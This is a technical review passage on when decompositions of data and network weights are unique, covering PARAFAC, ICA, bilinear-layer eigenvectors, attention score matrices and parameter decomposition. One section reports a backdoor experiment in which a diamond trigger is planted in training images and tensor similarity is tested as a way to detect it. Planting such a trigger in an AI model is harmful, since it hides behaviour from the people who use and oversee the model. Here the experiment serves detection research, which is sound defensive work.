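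Noise can favour one solution in a particular data set even if the underlying parts aren't unique, and every run would then agree. Split-half analysis guards against this by fitting the model separately to two halves of the samples. In the experiment with blocks, Harshman and Lundy divided the students into halves in two different ways. The right-hand component appeared in both halves for both divisions, and the left-hand component appeared in both halves for one of them. Models with three or four components fitted the data better, but failed the split-half test for both divisions.

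The test is weak if the halves are too similar, because both can then lead to the same wrong solution. Leftover scattered light, for instance, would distort both in the same way. Murphy and colleagues therefore recommend splits where the test could plausibly fail. In their own example, they took 224 water samples from four surveys of San Francisco Bay in different months and divided them by survey. The six components were less consistent than in a more even split, but similar enough to suggest that the main ones didn't change with the seasons. This is better evidence than a close match between two random halves, although it still doesn't identify the compounds.

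To identify a compound, chemists can compare a component's spectra with a library of known ones. A match can be wrong when different compounds have similar spectra, and a compound may have no match if acidity has changed its spectrum. If the library contains components from earlier PARAFAC models, a match may only mean that both models combined the same compounds into one component. A more direct test is to add a known amount of the suspected compound to the sample, because only that component should increase if the identification is right. Murphy and colleagues describe this method for a different purpose, converting a component's values into concentrations.

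### Separating radio users

In radio, the rank-one terms come from the design of the system. Phones that share a channel can transmit at the same time and on the same frequency if each multiplies every symbol it sends by its own short code. A base station with several antennas receives the sum of all the signals. Sidiropoulos, Giannakis and Bro (2000), in *Blind PARAFAC receivers for DS-CDMA systems*, showed that this sum fits the PARAFAC model. In the simplest case, with no long echoes, antenna i receives

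Σᵣ aᵢᵣcⱼᵣsₖᵣ

at position j of the code and symbol k. Here aᵢᵣ is the strength of user r at antenna i, cⱼᵣ is an entry of the user's code, and sₖᵣ is a symbol of the user's message.

If the received signal varied only over antennas and time, it would be a matrix, and we could split it into users in many ways. The users' codes supply a third mode. With two antennas and codes of length eight, Kruskal's theorem guarantees a unique split for up to eight users if their codes are linearly independent, their messages are linearly independent, and no two users have the same ratio of strengths at the two antennas. The receiver can therefore separate more users than it has antennas, without knowing their codes or positions.

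In simulations, where the true messages are known, the PARAFAC receiver performed almost as well as a standard non-blind receiver, which is given the information about the users that the PARAFAC receiver must work out. The PARAFAC receiver can't determine which message belongs to which user or how large each signal was, but a few symbols agreed in advance can resolve both.

The model fails when echoes last long enough for one symbol to run into the next. A user's contribution is then no longer a single rank-one term, so the decomposition needs block terms instead.

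### Independence instead of a third mode

Independent component analysis (ICA) separates signals that have only two modes, such as recordings from several microphones over time. It assumes that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others.

Suppose two sources s₁ and s₂ each take the values 1 and −1 at random. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so correlations alone can't distinguish them from the sources. But they aren't independent, because the difference must be 0 whenever the sum is 2, so ICA can rule them out. If the sources were Gaussian with equal variance, the sum and difference would be independent too, and nothing would distinguish them from the sources. In general, the sources are unique up to order and scale if they are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and there are at least as many recordings as sources.

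Independence works by supplying extra modes. Take the average product of every four recordings, and subtract the value it would have for Gaussian data with the same covariances. For independent sources, the resulting fourth-order tensor is

Σᵣ κᵣ aᵣ⊗aᵣ⊗aᵣ⊗aᵣ,

where aᵣ describes how strongly source r appears in each recording, and κᵣ measures how far the source is from Gaussian. This is a sum of rank-one terms. A Gaussian source has κᵣ = 0 and disappears from it.

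*Independent components in spectroscopic analysis of complex mixtures* (2010) tested ICA on mixtures of vitamins and of amino acids. It scored the results with an index that is zero when the recovered concentrations match the true ones up to order and scale. It then used the ICA spectra as the starting point for a second fit that required spectra and concentrations to be nonnegative. This requirement has a firmer basis than ICA's assumption of independence, since chemistry doesn't guarantee that the spectra of different compounds are independent.

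### Which of these grounds a trained network provides

PARAFAC recovered the true parts where people had reasons from outside the data to expect rank-one terms. Those reasons came from optics for dilute mixtures and from transmitter design for radio. When the physics changed, as with scattered light, PARAFAC still returned components, but they no longer corresponded to compounds.

The weights of a bilinear layer suit this kind of decomposition even better than chemical data do, because the architecture guarantees one term per hidden unit and a researcher can read the tensor without noise. But the hidden units may not differ enough to be separated. A chemist can prepare samples in different proportions, and an engineer can give every user a different code, but nobody assigns different output directions to the hidden units.

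The grounds for splitting activations this way are much weaker. One could arrange them in a tensor with modes for texts, layers and coordinates, but no law requires a feature to keep the same direction in every layer and change only in strength. Softmax also makes the weight of one token depend on the scores of all the others, so contributions don't simply add up as they do in a dilute solution, where the molecules barely interact. Independence is doubtful too, since the features of a text tend to occur together. For example, a text about case law is more likely than most to contain legal Latin.

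Researchers could supply some of the missing variation themselves. Harshman and Lundy describe fitting PARAFAC to covariance matrices instead of raw data, so individual habits no longer have to fit the model. For a network, researchers could collect several sets of text and compute a covariance matrix of one layer's activations for each set. These matrices determine the features' directions if there are no more features than dimensions and the features keep the same directions in every set, are uncorrelated within each set, and change in strength by different proportions between sets. These are assumptions about language and training, and a split-half test could show that they fail.

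Researchers can build a small network from parts they have chosen and test whether a method finds them, as chemists do with laboratory mixtures. But the true parts of a trained network such as a language model are unknown, as they are in lake water, where a stable component may still be several compounds that happen to vary together.

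## Experiments on the weights of bilinear networks

Researchers have studied trained bilinear networks in two ways using only the weights. Pearce and colleagues split each output into eigenvectors and describe what each eigenvector detects. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare the whole functions of two networks without splitting them into parts.

### Eigenvectors of a digit classifier

Pearce and colleagues began with small classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). An embedding matrix turns the pixels into a vector x, a single bilinear layer acts on x, and a final matrix gives a score for each class. To explain the score for one digit, they took that digit's row of the final matrix as the output direction u and formed the symmetric matrix Q described earlier, which they call the interaction matrix. Its eigenvectors split the score into squares, and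 the embedding matrix turns each eigenvector back into an image.

Only a few eigenvalues for each digit are far from zero. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal top stroke in two positions, and the next two detect the bottom curve. Negative eigenvalues lower the score, for instance when an upward curve appears where the top stroke should be. On Fashion-MNIST, the leading eigenvectors detect edges such as the gap between trouser legs. In an earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues kept only ten eigenvectors per digit in a network with 300 dimensions, and accuracy fell by less than one percent.

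Some eigenvectors can be understood only in combination with others. In the earlier paper, the three images that most strongly activate the top eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. Another eigenvector, with a negative eigenvalue, detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image and probably cancels this response. Someone who saw only the first eigenvector might call it a detector for 4s.

When there is no natural output direction, Pearce and colleagues use the higher-order singular value decomposition described earlier, which produces perpendicular output directions. On MNIST, the most important direction separates digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5.

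Training also affects how readable the eigenvectors are. Without added noise, many of them respond to rarely used pixels near the edge of the image. Adding noise during training removes these patterns. In the earlier paper, networks trained with noise and weight decay were as accurate as networks trained with neither. The test images therefore didn't determine the function or its parts.

### What agreement between runs shows

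Pearce and colleagues trained five networks of each size. The top eigenvectors for a digit had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs, with higher values for larger networks. The earlier paper reports about 0.9 for roughly the top five eigenvectors, but it paired each one with its best match in the other network, which is an easier test than comparing eigenvectors of the same rank. The similarity between networks with 30 dimensions and networks with 300 was 0.5 to 0.6.

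This agreement is evidence that separate runs learn similar functions. It doesn't show that the eigenvectors are the parts the networks use, because the method returns the same eigenvectors for the same interaction matrix, whatever the hidden units are. Other decompositions would also match across runs. Suppose two runs both learn 5x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 5x₂², the example used earlier. The top eigenvector is (1, 1) in both runs. Completing the square starting from x₁ gives (1, 0.4) as the first vector in both runs, so each method gives consistent results even though the two methods split the same function into different parts.

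Each run learns its own embedding, and the eigenvectors are perpendicular after the embedding but not as patterns of pixels. Two networks that give every image the same scores could therefore produce different patterns. The high similarity suggests that this had little effect on the leading eigenvectors, at least for these small networks.

The subspace that the leading vectors span may be more reliable than the individual vectors. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports a similar pattern for activations, where the input subspace is stable but the individual components vary.

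### A classifier with a known rule

One experiment used a task whose labelling rule was known. In 2023 Stephen Casper challenged interpretability researchers to work out how a network labelled MNIST images. The hidden rule was to answer "true" if an image was very similar to one particular picture of a 1 or to its negative. The original network wasn't bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and analysed the difference between its "true" and "false" scores.

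The interaction matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, and the others were close to zero. The leading eigenvector showed the target picture. Because its activation is squared, it responds equally to the picture and to its negative, as the rule requires. The smaller eigenvectors seemed to fit chance patterns in the training data and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

This result is stronger than agreement between runs, partly because the answer was known. It is also stronger because, if an interaction matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, the score is one square, c(t·x)², which determines t up to scale without assuming that anything is perpendicular. But a rule that depends on one picture can't test whether the method would separate several overlapping parts.

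Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to construct patterns that, when added to images, make a digit classifier mistake other digits for a chosen one. These patterns lowered accuracy much more than shuffled versions did, so the eigenvectors affect the output. As with the French and legal texts, this causal evidence doesn't rule out a different split.

### A circuit for "not"

Pearce and colleagues also trained a six-layer language model with bilinear layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Rows of the final matrix are less useful as output directions in a deep model, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and used the autoencoders' features instead.

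They highlight one feature in the fourth layer that is active on words such as "not" and makes words such as "good" more likely to follow. Its strongest interactions resemble an AND gate. It becomes active when one input feature marks a negation and another would otherwise make negative words such as "bad" more likely. Neither kind of input has much effect alone.

The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. If e₁ and e₂ are their eigenvectors, the main part of the computation is

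0.62(e₁·x)² − 0.66(e₂·x)² ≈ (0.79e₁·x + 0.81e₂·x)(0.79e₁·x − 0.81e₂·x).

The eigenvectors mix the two inputs of the gate, but the factors on the right may separate them. If the AND-gate account is correct, one factor should measure negation and the other sentiment. Unlike the squares, the factors are unique up to order and scale. This part of the account could therefore hold under a different method, but the choice to keep only two eigenvectors still depends on the coordinates.

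The two eigenvectors only approximate the feature. Their combined output has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it doesn't show how often such simple circuits occur.

They also looked at larger samples of features in three language models. With two eigenvectors, most features had correlations above 0.75 on the inputs where they were active. But the result depends heavily on the autoencoder that supplies the output directions. In one model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Two autoencoders that reconstruct the activations almost equally well can therefore lead to different conclusions about how simple the layer's computation is.

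### Comparing functions instead of parts

Tensor similarity, the cosine between symmetrised tensors introduced earlier, does not require choosing how to split a layer into parts. A layer's function determines its symmetrised tensor, so reordering hidden units, moving scale factors between weights, or swapping w and v does not change the score.

The two accounts of French and legal text show how tensor similarity differs from a direct comparison of weights. Both layers compute x₁² + x₂², one with the input vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other with (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Their tensor similarity is 1 because they compute the same function, even though the cosine between their matrices of input weights is 0.

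A score of 1 means that one function is a positive multiple of the other on every possible input, including inputs outside any test set.

Lower scores are harder to interpret because they depend on how we measure the angle. The layers x₁² and x₂² have no coefficients in common, so a plain cosine gives 0. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also describe a version that equals the average agreement between the outputs on random Gaussian inputs, which gives 1/3 here because both outputs are always positive. Both versions can be computed without running the layers on any inputs, and both give a score of 1 for the same pairs of layers.

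Real inputs aren't Gaussian, so they tested how well tensor similarity predicts agreement between networks' outputs on other data. They trained small bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine different input distributions. The correlation between tensor similarity and output similarity was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions. It fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10, probably because many of the weights then hardly affected the answer.

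### Networks with several layers

The tensor of a deep network is too large to write down, because each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore compute the score one layer at a time. They compare every output of one network's first layer with every output of the other's, use the resulting table to compare the second layers, and so on.

This is fast, but it symmetrises each layer separately instead of the whole network. A score of 1 still guarantees that two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, but a low score may only mean that they divide the computation between their layers differently. For example, suppose one network computes x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes x₁x₂ first and then squares it. Both output x₁²x₂², but their first layers have no terms in common,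 so the score is 0.

To include attention, they replace the softmax with a product of two scores. The output of a head for token i is then

Σⱼ (xᵢᵀS₁xⱼ)(xᵢᵀS₂xⱼ) Oxⱼ,

a polynomial of degree five. The head has two score matrices, and a token receives a large weight only if both scores are large. Nothing distinguishes the first score from the second, so we can't say that one selects tokens and the other adjusts the selection. For a single nonzero head without position encodings, unique factorisation does determine the pair of score matrices up to order and scale, provided each has rank at least two.

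### Four tests of tensor similarity

The first two tests used known changes to what a network had learned. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on house numbers from Google Street View (the SVHN data set), starting with the digits 0 to 4 and adding one digit at a time. They then removed 9 from the training data and later put it back. Tensor similarity grouped the stages by whether the data included 9. This was clearest in the part of the tensor that computes the score for 9, which after the removal again resembled its state before the network had learned the digit. Comparisons of outputs or raw weights gave much weaker signals.

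In another experiment, a network with 64 hidden units learned to add numbers modulo 113. Such networks often memorise their training examples first and generalise much later, which researchers call grokking. Accuracy on new examples jumped from chance to perfect. Tensor similarity kept changing after the jump, while the network was still settling on the frequencies it uses to do the addition. Accuracy did not show this later learning because it was already perfect.

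The third test was a backdoor. They added a small black diamond to 10 percent of the training images and labelled all of these as 9. The trained network answered 9 for 96 percent of images with the diamond, and its accuracy on clean test images was 81 percent. The table shows how sharply each measure separates the checkpoints before the change from those after it, calculated as the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

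| What is compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Whole tensors | 0.24 |
| Part of the tensor for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best if we already know the trigger. Tensor similarity doesn't require knowing the trigger, and we can compute it for all ten digits to see which has changed most. But it needs an earlier checkpoint for comparison, and we can't tell from a change in the score what the trigger looks like or whether the change is harmful.

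The last test used a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, eight heads per layer, no MLPs, and about 2.9 million weights. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several distinct periods of training, whereas existing measures mainly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't identify what changed between these periods. Because the model has two layers, some of the differences could come from computation moving between the layers without changing the model's overall function.

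### How well bilinear networks perform

These methods would be of little practical use if bilinear networks performed much worse than ordinary ones. Bilinear MLPs seem to perform nearly as well. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared language models with the same number of parameters and amount of computation. Their log-perplexity on new text (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU layers, 1.648 with bilinear layers and 1.636 with SwiGLU.

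Pearce and colleagues found a similar gap in a six-layer model trained on TinyStories. The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6 percent less training data. With equal training time, the losses were almost the same, 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained networks of one to four bilinear layers on images of house numbers. These networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks. Removing about 70 percent of the dimensions between layers in a three-layer network did not reduce its accuracy. The paper's method chooses which dimensions to keep based on the whole network, and it finds far simpler structure than an SVD of each layer does. It still relies on perpendicular directions, so its components are also a matter of convention.

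There is less evidence for bilinear attention. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that bilinear transformers perform comparably to standard ones on language tasks, but they don't compare their own attention model with a softmax version.

### Gated layers in deployed models

Many deployed language models use SwiGLU or similar gated layers, which differ from bilinear layers by one nonlinear function. In a SwiGLU layer, a hidden unit multiplies v·x by a function of w·x that is close to w·x when w·x is large and positive, and close to zero when w·x is large and negative. The unit therefore behaves like a bilinear unit on some inputs and contributes almost nothing on others. The layer has no single interaction matrix, so the eigenvector method does not give a single set of eigenvectors to interpret.

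The nonlinear function in a gated layer may make its hidden units easier to identify. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) reconstructed gated layers of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models from the layers' outputs. The reconstructions were close enough to suggest that a layer's input-output function largely determines its units. A claim about a gated unit could then be better founded than a claim about an eigenvector of a bilinear layer, although a unique unit may still be hard to interpret.

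One way to apply the eigenvector method to an ordinary network is to approximate the network with a quadratic function. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive formulas for the quadratic that best fits an MLP or a gated layer, assuming the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. For a ReLU network trained on MNIST, the quadratic explained over 95 percent of the variance in the outputs. They also fitted a linear approximation. Removing its four most important directions from the images reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50 percent, so the approximation had captured directions the network relies on. They left transformers to future work. The best quadratic and its eigenvectors also depend on the assumed input distribution.

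Another option is to convert the model. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, while gradually removing the nonlinear function from its gates. After 400 million tokens of training, the loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy they trained on the same data with the function left in. The converted model has exact interaction matrices, but conclusions drawn from them may not apply to the original, because fine-tuning may have changed how the model computes its answers. We can't use tensor similarity to check whether it did, because the original model isn't a polynomial.

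## Experiments on trained attention heads and other weight matrices

A bilinear layer's weights form a third-order tensor, which can have unique parts, but the score matrix S of an attention head is only a matrix. Henry and colleagues proved that the function of a softmax head determines S exactly, but this doesn't tell us how to split S into parts. Many different sets of query and key vector pairs produce the same S, just as many different sets of abilities could produce the same matrix of test scores. Anyone who claims that one part of S links verbs to their subjects and another links brackets to each other has used an additional criterion to choose those parts.

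### Different attention weights with the same output

Before researchers tried to split score matrices, they often read attention weights as a record of which tokens mattered. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner et al., 2020) showed that different attention weights can give the same head output when the sequence is longer than the head dimension. For example, if three tokens have the one-dimensional values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both give an average of 2, although the second token has the smallest weight in the first case and the largest in the second. With 512 tokens and a 64-dimensional head, the weights that give the same output form a family of at least 447 dimensions, even if they must add up to one.

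This ambiguity concerns one input at a time, so it doesn't contradict the theorem of Henry and colleagues, which uses a head's outputs on all inputs.

### Singular vectors

The simplest way to split S is to require that the parts be perpendicular. The SVD then gives pairs of directions, one for the attending token and one for the token it attends to, and the pairs are unique if the singular values are distinct and nonzero. The pairs don't depend on how the head factors S into query and key weights. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) mentions two studies of vision models that applied the SVD to query-key interactions and found channels for position and content.

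Singular vectors have the same weakness as the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer. They can change when we rescale a coordinate of the residual stream, even if we adjust the weights to keep every score the same.

We could instead define the inner product from data, weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Rescaling a coordinate would then have no effect, because the weighting would change with the activations. But the singular vectors would depend on the choice of texts, and the parts would still be perpendicular only because we required it.

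### Contrasts between chosen inputs

Lee and colleagues instead start by choosing a feature, such as the category of a word. They pair each query with keys that match it in that feature and keys that don't, while holding other features fixed. They then average the matrix qkᵀ over the matching pairs and subtract its average over the non-matching pairs. The SVD of this difference gives a subspace of the queries and a subspace of the keys that carry the feature.

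The first experiments applied the method to attention heads trained on an artificial task. Each of 16 tokens carried a label and two hidden variables. A final token carried the hidden variables of one of the 16, and the head had to find that token and output its label. When the two variables together had fewer dimensions than the head, the method recovered the number of dimensions of each. Exchanging two tokens' coordinates in both subspaces the method found moved all the attention from one token to the other, while the same exchange in random subspaces had a much smaller effect. When the variables together had more dimensions than the head, the head represented them in shared dimensions and the method no longer recovered the right numbers.

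The trained heads also seemed to treat each coordinate of a hidden variable separately, since the matrix of interactions between coordinates was nearly diagonal. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's units can be finer than the features a researcher has in mind. This conclusion needs more evidence in the version of the task with Gaussian variables. If the diagonal entries are equal, the score is a multiple of a dot product, which stays the same when we rotate both vectors together. The interaction matrix would then be diagonal in every rotated set of coordinates, so finding it diagonal in the original ones wouldn't show that they are special.

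The method also found structure in two language models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, where some heads pick out the items of a requested category from a list. For each of five categories, including fruits and animals, the difference matrix had rank one. Swapping coordinates between keys in the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved much, but not all, of the attention to an item of the wrong category, so these heads also use something the method missed.

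Other heads are used to answer questions such as which box the jam is in. Lee and colleagues looked for one subspace that encodes the item's position in the list and another that encodes its identity. The position subspace usually had two or three dimensions, and the identity subspace had nine or ten. Exchanging coordinates in both subspaces moved most of the attention to a different box.

How much of this is unique depends on the rank. A rank-one difference determines its query and key directions up to scale, so a claim about the direction for fruit is well defined once we have chosen the pairs of inputs, whereas a rank-nine difference determines only a query subspace and a key subspace. The measured effects also depend on conventions. Lee and colleagues use perpendicular projection to decide which part of a key lies in the subspace, but the harmless changes of query and key coordinates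 described earlier don't preserve right angles. When they divide a score between position and identity, they assign any overlap between the two subspaces to whichever they remove first.

The criterion also requires someone to think of the feature beforehand. Lee and colleagues leave a version without chosen pairs to future work.

### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

Every score matrix S splits uniquely into a symmetric part, ½(S + Sᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, ½(S − Sᵀ). Ignoring position, the symmetric part gives the average of the scores that two tokens assign to each other, and the antisymmetric part gives half the difference. The split doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the residual stream. But the symmetric part usually has twice the rank of S, so a single head of the same size couldn't compute it.

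O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, examined this split in all 9,512 heads of 14 language models, including GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. In every head, the symmetric part had exactly *d* positive and *d* negative eigenvalues, where *d* is the head dimension.

This regularity comes from the algebra of attention scores, not from language. A token's score with itself is a sum of products (q·x)(k·x), one for each pair of a query vector and a key vector. Each product, like the one in a bilinear unit, is the sum of one positive square and one negative square. If all the query and key vectors of a head are linearly independent, there are as many positive eigenvalues as positive squares, and as many negative eigenvalues as negative squares. O'Desky proves that this holds for almost all weights whenever the head dimension is at most half the width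 of the stream.

Migliarini earlier reported that 33 of 64 eigenvalues were negative in one GPT-2 head, and suggested that the negative eigenvalues made the head suppress the token it was reading. But Migliarini counted only the 64 eigenvalues largest in absolute value. The head has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, as does every GPT-2 head, so the presence of negative eigenvalues can't explain why this head behaves differently from others, although their sizes might.

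Training does affect the sizes. For random weights, the symmetric part accounts for just over half of the squared size of S on average. Depending on the model, 76 to 99 percent of heads exceeded that baseline. The positive eigenvalues outweighed the negative ones in 57 percent of all heads, and the reverse was true in 14 percent. These comparisons again depend on the coordinates. If the symmetric part has eigenvalues 2 and −1, storing the second coordinate at a third of its size changes them to 2 and −9. O'Desky separates the properties that depend on the inner product from those that don't, and says that the measures don't by themselves identify what a head computes.

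### Splitting weights by when the network needs them

Parameter decomposition uses a trained network's inputs to choose among the possible ways to split its weights. It searches for a way to write the weights as a sum of components so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

Suppose a weight matrix is the 2×2 identity, and its two input coordinates measure how French and how legal a text is. We can split the matrix as

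(1, 0)⊗(1, 0) + (0, 1)⊗(0, 1)

or as

½(1, 1)⊗(1, 1) + ½(1, −1)⊗(1, −1).

If every text is either French or legal but never both, the first split needs one component per text and the second needs two, so the criterion selects the first. If most texts are both French and legal to varying degrees, both splits need two components and the criterion doesn't favor either. Variety in the inputs can therefore single out one split, as a third mode does for a tensor. Sparse autoencoders similarly assume that each activation is made of few components.

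In January 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They trained the components to add up to the network's weights, to have low rank and to involve few layers. For each input, they used gradients to estimate which components mattered most, and trained those alone to reproduce the output. They tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One represented more features than it had dimensions, another computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method found the mechanisms in all three, to within a small error.

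Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition was hard to use on larger models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, point out that each component took as much memory as the whole network and that gradients are often a poor guide to which components matter. The method also worked only for a narrow range of settings, including the number of components an input needs, which nobody would know in advance for a real model.

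Their June 2025 version uses rank-one components, each confined to one weight matrix. A small auxiliary network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. During training, the method multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1, requires the output to stay the same, and penalises large values of g. Removing a component with g = 0, completely or partly, must therefore leave the output unchanged, whichever other unimportant components are removed with it. If two components cancel each other, removing both has no effect but removing one does, so both count as important.

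This version recovered the mechanisms of the same small networks and of two harder ones. One of the harder networks compresses five features into two dimensions, multiplies them by the identity matrix and expands them again. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) explain in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that the decomposition gives one component per feature for the first and last matrices, but splits the identity matrix into two components that are active on every input. Only the sum of these two components matters, so there is no reason to expect another run to find the same two. The criterion isolates the mechanism as a rank-two block, but the split of that block into components is as arbitrary as it would be for any other matrix.

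### Decomposing a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, dated April 2026 and posted as a preprint in October, applied the approach to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. It added a search for the most harmful way to reduce the supposedly unimportant components, and trained the decomposition to withstand that too. This stricter requirement rules out, for example, a decomposition with a separate component for every training text, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. Such a decomposition would need only one component for each input, but it would reveal nothing about how the model works. It fails the requirement because switching on some of the other components would ruin the output.

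A second addition deals with a form of the shared-vector problem. If two mechanisms have the same output vector u, then

u⊗v₁ + u⊗v₂ = u⊗(v₁ + v₂),

so a single rank-one component can contain both. If no text uses both mechanisms, the merged version needs one component per text, and so does the separate version. To break the tie, the method penalises frequently used components more than in proportion to their use. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes this penalty as one possible stand-in for simplicity, with no reason to believe that it is the best.

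The decomposition split 24 weight matrices into 9,972 rank-one components and used an average of 205 at each token. With all components switched on, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. When the method randomly reduced the unimportant components, the loss rose to 2.84, which the original model had reached after about 27 percent of its training.

The decomposition was much less robust when a search chose which components to remove. After 20 search steps, removing the worst combination found changed the model's predictions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant components therefore severely disrupts the output. Complete robustness may be an unrealistic requirement, since a search can also exploit small random effects of weights that an input hardly uses, but it is unclear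 how much robustness is enough.

### Components that cross attention heads

In the model's second attention layer, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* finds 15 components in the query weights, 48 in the key weights, 226 in the value weights and 97 in the output weights. We can write each head's score as a sum over pairs of a query component and a key component, so we can examine each pair's contribution.

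One such pair is active on nearly every token and directs attention to recent tokens. It acts in several of the layer's six heads, including the one that most consistently attends to the previous token. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them, while removing any other query component had little effect. A more specialised query component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with one key component for "it" and another that responds most strongly to "there", which lets the model detect phrases like "there is". Both interactions occur mostly in one head.

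No query or key component lies entirely within one head. This is weak evidence that the computation is spread across heads, because the method treats the query weights of all six heads as one matrix, and a typical rank-one part of that matrix has some weight in each head. The amount of weight in a head also depends on the choice of query and key coordinates. The removal experiment is better evidence, as is each pair's contribution to the scores, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

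This is consistent with the theorem that the function of a softmax layer determines its heads, because a layer can have unique heads and still use several of them for one task. The theorem doesn't imply that each head is a useful unit for explaining behaviour, and it doesn't guarantee that the components are unique.

### Agreement between runs

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also compares decompositions of the same model from different random starting points. It matches each component with the most similar one in the other run and averages the cosine similarities.

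| What is compared | After training | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Input vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one components | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The agreement is well above chance but far below what we would expect if the parts were unique. The figure for whole components is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their vectors. Transcoders, which are wide networks that imitate an MLP with sparsely active units, did slightly worse when trained on the model's final output (0.44 for the better of two types). They did much better when trained to reproduce the output of each layer (up to 0.81). As with the eigenvectors of bilinear networks, higher agreement doesn't show that the model uses those parts.

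The number of components varied less between runs than the components themselves. When the researchers varied the number of available slots from half to four times the usual number, the decomposition always used between 6,500 and 7,000 components. Only 2.7 percent of the components in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest, which suggests that extra slots don't split components further. But components from different runs were generally not very similar, and a component with no match also counts as unsplit.

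*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that a whole space of decompositions may meet its criteria equally well, rather than a single correct one. Nobody seems to have proved a uniqueness theorem for these criteria, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is between equally good decompositions and how much comes from imperfect training.

In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey found closer agreement on a much narrower problem. They looked only for the components that the same model uses when it completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Training on these two prompts alone would leave the components arbitrary in every direction that neither prompt activates, so they also trained on ordinary text, where one unrestricted remainder per weight matrix does whatever computation the components don't.

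Two runs gave very similar input vectors. The output vectors were less similar for the query and key weights, perhaps because queries and keys can change together without affecting the attention scores much. Of the 77 components, 69 also appeared when Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model for each prompt separately.

But the full decomposition uses 1,708 components on these prompts. The method can merge mechanisms in one matrix that are always active together on the chosen inputs, so the narrower problem has parts that are coarser as well as more stable. Harshman and Lundy warned about this outcome, in which two components merge and repeated runs agree on the merged one.

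The components can still support precise interventions. In a larger, 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the output directions of components specific to each prompt, and the model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". Its predictions on most other text barely changed. They tried only two pairs of components, and the prompts are an easy case because the model has memorised them.

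### Redundant mechanisms

A network may have two mechanisms that can each do the same job alone. Parameter decomposition may then leave one out, because describing only one takes fewer components. If the two are equally simple, the criterion doesn't determine which one to keep, so two runs could yield different mechanisms and both reproduce the output.

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on a small network with two attention layers that had to copy a number. During training, they often switched off one layer at random, so each learned to copy the number alone. The decomposition missed many of the attention components.

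To check whether decompositions of language models also miss duplicate components hidden in the remainder, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed each component from the full model and, separately, from a version that contained only the components the decomposition had marked as active. If there is a hidden duplicate, the removal should do little harm to the full model and more harm to the reduced one. They saw no sign of missing duplicates for the numpy and pandas prompts in the 12-layer model, but they did see signs of them in a decomposition of the four-layer model for CSS. The test works only when the duplicate compensates almost completely for the removed component, so it covers a small fraction of components and could miss other duplicates. They add that nobody has yet solved the problem for full decompositions either.

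## Experiments on activations

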